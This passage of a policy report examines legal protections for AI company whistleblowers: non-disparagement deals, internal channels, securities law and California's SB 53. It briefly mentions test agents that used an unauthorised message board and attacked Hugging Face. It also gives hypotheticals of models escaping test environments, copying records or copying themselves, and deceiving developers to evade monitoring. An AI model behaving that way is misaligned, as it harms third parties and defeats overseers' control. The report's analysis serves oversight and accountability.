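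These terms can also silence people whom the company could not lawfully punish. The law may protect the engineer if she reports to a government agency, but she may not know that, and she may not learn it from the contract.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all their vested shares.

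A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their shares. In two cases that Vox examined, the paperwork expired after seven days. OpenAI offered only shares that the employees had already earned in return for their lifelong silence. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called the threat to their shares "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

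Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a confidentiality agreement when he left OpenAI in April 2024. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this put nearly $2 million in vested shares at risk, which he said was about 85% of his family's wealth. Because he had not signed, he could tell Vox that he had lost trust in the ability of OpenAI's leaders to handle very advanced AI responsibly.

Altman responded the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and that the provision should not have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Four days later Vox published documents that made it harder to believe he hadn't known. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 for the company that held employees' shares, and the papers gave that company broad power to cancel the shares or block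 their sale. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that other senior executives had signed such documents too. One was Jason Kwon, who also signed the separation letter and later represented OpenAI at the Sydney hearing. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, but a committee could show it to him and ask whether he had.

OpenAI reversed its policy within a week of the first report. It told former employees that it would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo would keep his. It also dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from their existing non-disparagement promises. The exceptions were those to whom the company had made the same promise. Former employees still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret.

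That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about a wider set of agreements, including employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. Their letter alleged that workers could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to waive their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. A federal rule forbids companies from impeding reports to the SEC. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such reports. There is no public sign that the SEC acted against OpenAI over the agreements, though the agency often closes complaints without saying so.

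### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

A similar clause in some of Google DeepMind's British contracts came to light in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC on 21 October that in principle she could never criticise the company. The same day Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who had resigned, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said the clause made no exception for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

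British law voids such a clause insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure. But the disclosure has to concern something like a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety, so someone who simply thinks Google should not work with armies may not qualify. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, one employee told the *Washington Post* that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

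On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. New contracts no longer restrict criticism after employment ends, but Google had not amended existing ones by early November. The assurance gives some protection to people who signed the old version, but Google could withdraw it more easily than a contract term.

### What an adequate internal channel would do

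The OpenAI staff who saw agents misbehaving in late May 2026 needed a way to get that information to people who could stop the tests. An adequate channel would have worked roughly as follows:

1. Anyone likely to see a problem can report it, including contractors, former employees and outside testers.
2. They can report anonymously and still answer follow-up questions.
3. The investigator understands the technology, can see the records and had no part in the decision under review. Company lawyers should not be in charge, because their duty is to the company.
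4. The investigator acknowledges the report within days and has a fixed date for a first finding, with a much shorter one if the model is still running.
5. The person reporting can go directly to the board if the investigator is slow or the report concerns the chief executive.
6. They learn what the company found and did, they can appeal, and someone checks later whether they have suffered retaliation.
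7. They can go to a regulator or legislator at any point without asking permission.

### What the companies have published

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a non-profit known as AIWI, launched a campaign in July 2025 asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. At the time, only OpenAI had published one, a three-page document from October 2024. More than 35 people and organisations have signed the campaign's call.

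Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy on one kind of report, which AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reviewed. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published theirs, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), and none seems to have done so by December 2026. xAI, now part of SpaceX, told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, that it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to xAI employees.

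| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and other service providers; the EU terms add former employees | Employees and board members; apparently research partners too | Unpublished, though xAI's policy covers only employees |
| Subjects covered | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Unpublished |
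| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside firm's software | Unpublished |
| Who investigates | Misconduct: an investigation team. Safety: compliance staff and technical experts, in an informal review | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Unpublished |
| Deadlines | Misconduct: acknowledgement within 2 working days, update within 30 days. Safety: none | Not described in AIWI's review | Unpublished |
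| Access to the board | Compliance staff may pass a report to a board committee; no direct route | Not described in AIWI's review | Unpublished |
| Feedback | Notice when the case or review ends; no appeal | Not described in AIWI's review | Unpublished |
| Going outside | Any government authority or Congress, without telling OpenAI | Not described in AIWI's review | Unpublished |

AIWI found that OpenAI's new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, and praised the deadlines. But they appear only in the section on misconduct. When someone reports a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation, and promises only to say when the review is over.

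In a case like the one in May, a 30-day deadline would have run out in late June, before the agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. There is no evidence that anyone used the channel, and a deadline might not have changed the decision, but it would have forced someone to answer. The policy also treats an intentional breach of OpenAI's safety rules as misconduct but lists non-compliance with the company's main safety framework as a safety concern. An employee may therefore have to guess whether a breach was deliberate to know which procedure applies.

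Anthropic's published policy covers much less. It applies to breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own commitments on managing dangerous capabilities, which Anthropic can rewrite. An employee who thinks those commitments are too weak has nothing to report under the reporting policy. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was the co-founder Jared Kaplan when AIWI wrote, go to the president, Daniela Amodei. She is the chief executive's sister, so a board member from outside the company would be a better choice. However, Anthropic has promised to monitor how well the reporting policy works, with internal and external reviews. AIWI says no other leading AI company has publicly promised this.

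California now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, so the companies with unpublished policies may well have working channels, but outsiders cannot tell. None of the major AI companies publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make them. By comparison, AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their cases. Even a good policy may also be hard to rely on in court, because US companies can usually dismiss staff at will and AIWI warns that a promise in an internal policy often creates no enforceable right.

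### Whether employees know about the channels and trust them

There is little public evidence on how employees view company reporting channels. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies, and reports that "a large share" did not know of or understand their company's system. In its anonymous survey, one respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected that using them would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. A former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone took the whistleblowing training.

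AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, or how it recruited them. People who answer a whistleblower group's questions probably distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. The answers are therefore evidence that some AI employees distrust company reporting channels, but not of how many do. No survey on this question seems to have a published sample size and recruitment method.

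Figures from other industries suggest that the distrust is reasonable. AIWI cites 2021 SEC data in which three-quarters of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, and a separate figure that 95% of retaliation cases involved people who had done so. This does not mean that 95% of internal reporters suffer retaliation. An employer can hardly retaliate over a confidential SEC report it doesn't know about, so nearly all known cases will involve people who reported internally.

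### The argument over secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. OpenAI (2026) argues that its trade secrets also matter to US national security, and it forbids current and former employees from revealing them except in protected disclosures. A rival or a foreign government could use a leaked model design, and some test transcripts could help attackers. An employee may not be able to judge whether a disclosure is harmless.

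Critics reply that a company with full control over its information can use these reasons to hide embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones. They gained a new example in early October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni says investigators asked for his messages with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for that review.

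All three researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI refers to a breach beyond what the researchers described but does not specify it, and outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

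*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by AIWI founder Koch and two co-authors (2026), argues that the dismissals contradict OpenAI's commitment to work with an outside evaluator, which it had made two days earlier by signing a White House accord. But a company can work with an evaluator and still punish leaks without contradicting itself. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

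Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns, which may be the larger problem. He wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors.

Such rules might look like Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced that October. METR's staff get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's employees should share information with them unless it falls into a listed category, such as model architectures (the models' internal designs), and an engineer can check the list before speaking.

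A narrow exception to a confidentiality agreement is harder to write when the confidential information is itself the source of the risk. Balesni and his colleagues feared that new architectures would make models' reasoning unreadable, and an evaluator who isn't allowed to learn about architectures could miss this problem. The company could let staff tell the evaluator how much of a model's reasoning humans can still read, without explaining the design. If the evaluator needed the design itself, a few named people could inspect it on the company's premises. Employees should also be free to take the full details to a government agency that can keep them secret.

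Non-disparagement agreements need no such compromise. A company can give up its right to forbid criticism without exposing trade secrets or dangerous technical detail, because a non-disclosure agreement already covers both.

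## Which disclosures US law already protects

A company that gives up all its non-disparagement agreements can still dismiss an employee for criticising it. Most Americans in private companies work at will, so their employer can dismiss them at any time, for almost any reason or none. The First Amendment does not protect them, because it restrains the government, not private employers. An employee of an AI company who speaks out is legally protected only if a particular law makes an exception for what they did.

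No general federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has protected them only one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a Labor Department agency, investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal statutes, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. These statutes cover subjects such as food safety and lorry driving, but not AI.

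The table covers the general laws most likely to matter to AI staff. For each law, it lists who is protected, what they may report and to whom, and what they can get if the company retaliates. This is not legal advice, and the details can decide a case, so anyone thinking of making a disclosure should talk to a lawyer first.

| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | What they can get | Deadline |
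|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and some contractors | Suspected fraud on shareholders, some other frauds, and breaches of SEC rules | A supervisor, a federal agency, or any member or committee of Congress | Their job back, lost pay with interest, legal costs and other losses | 180 days |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees of listed or private companies | Suspected breaches of securities law | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation | Their job back, double the lost pay, legal costs | Usually six years |
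| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | SEC staff | Nothing directly, but the SEC can fine the company | None for the employee |
| Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | A suspected violation of any law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court, under seal | A defence against trade-secret claims, but not against dismissal | None |
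| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | A suspected breach of any federal, state or local law or regulation | A manager, a colleague with power to investigate, a government agency, or a public body holding an inquiry | Lost pay, damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Usually three years |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most employees who are not managers | Pay and working conditions, when acting with or for colleagues | Almost anyone, including journalists | Their job back and lost pay | Six months |

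### The securities laws and *Digital Realty*

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, also forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud. It protects employees who reasonably believe there was fraud, even if they are mistaken. The ban covers threats, harassment and demotion as well as dismissal, according to OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. Employees must first complain to the Labor Department. If it has not reached a final decision after 180 days, they can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The company cannot make them waive these rights or force them into arbitration, so an arbitration clause like those in many AI contracts would not keep the dispute private.

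The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous in most respects. An employee can go directly to court, has much longer to do it and can recover twice the lost pay. The act also set up a programme that rewards people whose tips lead to large penalties. But federal appeals courts have let companies send Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to arbitration.

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, ran into a bigger weakness in the law. The company fired him in 2014 after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC, and he missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. So he sued under Dodd-Frank. Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) explained that a 2011 SEC rule supported him because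 it protected people who reported only to their employer.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 against Somers because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and he had not done so. The Court added that someone who reports to both the SEC and the company is covered even if the company retaliates only because of the internal report. Reporting to both is common. *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (Vanatko, 2018) cites the Court's figure that about 80% of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had first reported internally.

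The ruling gives a careful employee a reason to write to the SEC before telling a manager, or on the same day. Telling only the SEC would be a poor choice if a dangerous test is still running, because a manager can stop it that afternoon and the SEC almost certainly can't. The protection also does not depend on the SEC acting on the report, which matters because the SEC receives so many. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counted about 27,000 tips, although two people sent roughly 12,000 of them.

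SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a report to the agency's staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC brought 11 cases over such conduct, more than in any earlier year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. In 2024 whistleblowers made much the same allegation about OpenAI's agreements. But an employee can't sue under the rule, so it helps only if the SEC takes up the case.

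### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its US staff can now use the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act protects an engineer who tells her manager or a member of Congress that the company has misled shareholders, even if she never contacts the SEC. It probably does not help anyone Anthropic dismissed before it registered its shares.

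SpaceX listed in June, so the Act should also cover staff of its SpaceXAI unit. Employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft in the United States have had this protection for years. Courts have generally refused to apply it to people who work abroad, which would leave out Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

OpenAI is still private and does not plan to list until next year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). Its staff might seek protection under Sarbanes-Oxley as employees of a contractor, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the Act can protect people who work for a listed company's private contractors. But lower courts have been reluctant to extend this to every business that sells to a listed company.

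OpenAI employees can use Dodd-Frank, because the laws against securities fraud also apply when a private company sells shares to investors. But they have to report to the SEC. An OpenAI engineer who tells only her manager that investors were misled is in the same position as Somers, with state law as her main protection.

An employee of a private company would also find it harder to notice the deception. A listed company publishes a prospectus and quarterly reports, which any employee can compare with what happened in the test laboratory, but a private company can make the same claims in a confidential presentation that most of its staff never see.

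### Trade secrets, California law and collective complaints

An employee who reports wrongdoing often has to reveal confidential information to explain it. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress passed in 2016, nobody is liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If an employer doesn't give an employee this notice, it can still sue them but cannot recover extra damages or legal fees.

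The immunity does not always prevent a lawsuit. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken boxes of documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case because of the immunity, but the judge refused because Loftus first had to show what he had taken and why. The section covers claims under trade-secret law and does not mention breach of contract, so a company might sue for that instead.

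California Labor Code 1102.5 covers far more subjects than the securities laws, protecting employees who report a suspected breach of almost any law or regulation. It also bars retaliation against employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that a report counts even if the recipient already knew about the problem. That is useful in an AI company, where several people may notice the same incident and each assume that another has reported it.

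The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. They can take their complaint to journalists or lawmakers, but it has to concern their interests as employees. In *NLRB v. Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians who, during a pay dispute, had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes and did not mention the dispute. AI researchers who jointly complain that 80-hour weeks are causing mistakes in safety tests have a good chance of protection. The 1,100 employees who asked the government in July 2026 to support pacing AI development probably had a much smaller chance, since their letter was about public policy.

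### Three invented cases

Suppose three people work in California for the same publicly traded AI company. A test engineer finds that the prospectus said every model had passed a test for biological-weapons risk, when one model never took it. A security analyst finds that a model escaped its test environment and copied another company's customer records, and that managers decided to tell nobody. A researcher thinks the next training run will produce a model that people cannot control, although no law forbids the run. The general laws would protect them roughly as follows.

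| Whom they tell | Engineer: investors misled | Analyst: hidden breach | Researcher: lawful but dangerous training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | Sarbanes-Oxley and California law | California law, if she reasonably suspects a violation | Nothing |
| A regulator | The same, plus Dodd-Frank if it is the SEC | California law, if she reasonably suspects a violation | Nothing |
| Congress | Sarbanes-Oxley | Probably California law, if a committee is investigating | Nothing |
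| A journalist | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| The public | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Perhaps California's law on political activity |

The engineer has the strongest position, as long as she doesn't take her concerns to journalists. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors at the aircraft maker told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and Boeing fired them. They argued that a news story could lead the government to investigate. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley protects only disclosures to the recipients it lists, which do not include reporters.

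The company might answer that it had warned investors about the dangers of AI. Anthropic, for example, warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A general warning makes it harder to argue that investors did not know the technology was risky, but it wouldn't excuse a false statement about a particular test. A warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 the same appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for warning that others might misuse its data when it already knew about Cambridge Analytica.

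The analyst's case is uncertain because she has to identify a law that the company may have broken. This would be easy if an intruder had taken the company's own user data. California requires businesses to notify residents whose personal data was stolen, and since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But these rules are mainly written for companies that suffer a breach, whereas this company's model caused one. The analyst could say she suspected that the intrusion broke computer crime laws, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent, and nobody intended the intrusion. California's frontier AI statute, which requires large developers to report some incidents, would give her a better argument.

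Her protection also depends on whom she tells. The company that lost the records is the obvious one to warn, but Section 1102.5 does not clearly protect her if she does, because that company is neither her manager nor a government agency. The section probably covers testimony to a congressional committee investigating the incident, because the committee is a public body holding an inquiry. It is less clear whether it covers a phone call to the office of one interested senator. A subpoena would help her with the confidentiality agreement, since a court is unlikely to punish her for answering it, but it wouldn't turn a lawful incident into a violation.

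The researcher has the least protection because he is not reporting a violation, though he may well be right that the training run is dangerous and may be the person best placed to know. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank require a suspected breach of particular laws, while Section 1102.5 and the trade-secret immunity require a suspected breach of some law. If he gives a senator technical details of the model to explain his fears, the company could dismiss him and perhaps also sue him.

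An employee would be safer giving only his opinion, as Jacob Coxon did. California forbids employers from controlling their staff's political activities, which the state's supreme court has interpreted to include promoting a cause. That might protect a researcher who publicly campaigns for a bill to pause AI, but it may not protect one who simply says his employer is reckless.

The researcher would have a stronger case if he worked in New York. Since 2022, section 740 of the state's labour law has protected employees who report something they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if it is legal. They can report it to a supervisor or a public body, which includes Congress and its individual members. Normally they must first make a good-faith effort to tell the employer. An AI researcher could have difficulty showing that a danger is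 "specific". A court might accept a test in which the model copied itself to another server but reject an estimate that the next model has a 10% chance of escaping control.

There is a reasonable argument for protecting only disclosures about suspected illegality. A court can decide whether an employee had grounds to suspect a crime, but it is poorly equipped to decide whether a forecast about an untrained model was reasonable. Employers also worry that any researcher who lost an argument about risk could become very hard to dismiss. The argument is weaker for AI than for most industries because legislators have written few rules for advanced models. A chemical engineer who sees a dangerous process can often find a regulation against it. An AI researcher worried about a training run often can't, which may be more because the technology is new than because the run is safe.

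The company's own promises can sometimes give the researcher legal protection. If the company has told investors that it will not train a model beyond a certain capability without specified safeguards, and the researcher knows that the safeguards are missing, he can report a suspected deception of investors and have the same protections as the engineer. This gives companies a reason to keep the promises they make to investors, but also to make fewer of them.

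### How an employee proves retaliation

A company that dismisses a whistleblower will usually give another reason, such as poor performance. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee has to show that they made a protected report, that the company knew or suspected it, that the company then harmed them, and that the report was a contributing factor in its decision to do so, though not necessarily the main one. The company can still win by showing with "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway, which is a higher standard than the employee has to meet. California uses a very similar test for Section 1102.5. Dodd-Frank does not spell out this lighter test, so an employee may need stronger proof.

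The Supreme Court made retaliation claims easier for employees to win in *Murray v. UBS* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the Swiss bank UBS, and had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to support their strategies. UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint, although the supervisor had recently given him a strong review, according to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). A jury found for Murray, but the Second Circuit appeals court in New York threw out the verdict because he had not had to prove that UBS meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that employees do not have to prove retaliatory intent, which is very hard to do without their managers' private messages.

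Murray still lost his $903,300 verdict and $1.77 million for legal bills, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) held, by two votes to one, that this definition was too loose and that the report must actually have helped to cause the dismissal. The judges gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of being sued before it dismisses a whistleblower. In that case the report affected the decision but may not have helped to cause it. On 24 November 2025, almost 14 years after the dismissal, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*.

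Where an employee works may therefore affect the result. The Second Circuit acknowledged that other appeals courts had used the looser wording, including the one that covers California, though in a railway case. An Anthropic employee in San Francisco might face a slightly easier test than a colleague in New York.

After *Murray*, a careful employee would gather evidence of timing and cause rather than malice. Useful records include the date of the report, which managers knew about it, the employee's earlier performance reviews and the reason the company gave at the time for acting against them. Reporting in writing makes most of this easier to prove. Copying company files is riskier, because Sarbanes-Oxley protects only lawful acts and courts have reached different results when employees took documents as evidence.

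None of this helps if the original report was not protected. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister a few weeks after she objected to ChatGPT's adult mode. The timing could help show a link, which the company denies. But a court would first ask whether she had reported a suspected violation of law or had disagreed with a product decision.

### How often claims succeed

Few employees win a formal ruling. OSHA's yearly tables list 803 determinations, or recorded outcomes, on Sarbanes-Oxley complaints over the six fiscal years to September 2023.

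| Outcome | Determinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found that the complaint had merit | 9 | 1% |
| The two sides settled | 156 | 19% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 | 58% |
| The employee moved the case to a federal court | 89 | 11% |
| The employee withdrew | 83 | 10% |

About a fifth of these determinations were favourable rulings or settlements. The rate has probably not changed much over the years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 21% of complaints closed in the 2007 fiscal year had outcomes that favoured the whistleblower, nearly all through settlements, and it thought the true figure might be nearer 19%. The comparison is rough because the GAO's count included all the laws OSHA then enforced.

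These figures do not show how likely an employee with a good case is to succeed. They include complaints that were filed too late or concerned something the Act does not cover. They leave out the outcomes of the 89 court cases and any disputes that settled before a complaint was filed. The tables also omit settlement amounts, and a company can settle a weak claim for a small sum to avoid legal fees. There seems to be no official count of Dodd-Frank retaliation claims, which go directly to court or arbitration.

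OSHA has also had fewer people to investigate complaints. Its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey, while new cases rose to 3,352, above the 2018 to 2023 average of 3,027. The budget proposal for the 2027 fiscal year would move 38 of the 114 to a new civil rights office in the Labor Department, and that office would take over all retaliation cases except those about workplace safety. An Anthropic employee's Sarbanes-Oxley complaint would then go to the new office, which would also run several unrelated civil rights programmes.

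## Laws in force that protect AI employees who report risks

General whistleblower laws offer almost no protection to a researcher in California who thinks a lawful training run will produce a model that people cannot control. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which protects some AI employees who report a danger even if it breaks no law. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Connecticut and Illinois have since copied parts of it.

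An employee's job and location both affect their legal protection. Suppose a safety evaluator and a sales engineer at the same company each discover that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, the evaluator from a test and the engineer while preparing a customer demonstration. The company has broken no law and none of its published safety rules. Both employees warn a government authority, and the company dismisses them. A contractor who ran the same test also warns the authority and loses her contract.

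| Where they work | Main law | Safety evaluator | Sales engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, since January 2026 | Protected | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| Connecticut | SB 5, since October 2026 | Partly protected | Unprotected | Probably unprotected |
| Illinois | General whistleblower act; SB 315 from January 2027 | Protected | Protected | Probably unprotected |
| New York | General labour law | Protected | Protected | Protected |
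| European Union | Whistleblower Directive | Protected only if they suspect a breach of EU law | The same | The same |
| United Kingdom | Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | Protected | Protected | Usually protected |

### Whom SB 53 covers and what they can report

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that in January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet the computing threshold, and only OpenAI also met the revenue threshold. The list has probably grown since. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so employees may not know whether the law covers their company.

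California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or loss of property. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. LawAI notes that a court could read the definition broadly, to cover everyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to cover only part of the safety team.

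A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
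- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information that is publicly available elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but the threshold is hard to apply to a technology that has not yet killed 50 people in one incident. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall short. A model that threatened hundreds of people in separate incidents might also fall short.

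The OpenAI staff who noticed agents misbehaving in late May 2026 would have had this difficulty. An agent that uses an unauthorised message board may be evading control, but that is far from causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The staff might have had a better case if they could show that the company was breaking its own safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework, and it forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

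Breaking either rule violates state law, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a manager or a government agency. The sales engineer would gain protection if his company had told the public that its model could not help with biological weapons. The contractor would still be unprotected, because both laws cover only employees. This gap is serious because companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

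### Where a Californian employee can take a report

A covered employee can report a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. An evaluator who wants to tell a senator about a danger that breaks no law would be safer telling the attorney general, who may pass the report to the state legislature or the federal government.

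SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists or private safety groups, so it would not have covered the kind of disclosure that OpenAI accused three researchers of making to an outside researcher in October 2026. The three researchers deny the accusation.

LawAI says the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, so the office may not be able to do much with a report. The evaluator could keep her job while the company continues with the model.

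Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. These rules go further than OpenAI's published policy, which promises people who raise safety concerns only a notice when the review ends.

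Employees can use the internal channel if they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who sincerely reports a weakly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly but have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them. LawAI adds that the law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters. Identifying a reporter would not be hard if only a dozen people knew about the test.

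### Burden of proof and remedies

SB 53 uses much the same burden of proof as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. She can also seek damages under California's other employment laws.

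The most useful remedy may be an early injunction, a court order that stops the retaliation while the employee's case continues. To get one, she needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter her colleagues from reporting, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Trevor Murray's retaliation case against UBS lasted almost 14 years, so an order that quickly restored an evaluator's job could help her more than damages much later.

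According to LawAI, the government's penalty for retaliation, such as firing an employee who reported a catastrophic risk, is up to $10,000 per violation. That is tiny compared with these companies' revenue, and a hundredth of the $1 million maximum fine for a large developer that fails to publish a required safety document. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more than either penalty.

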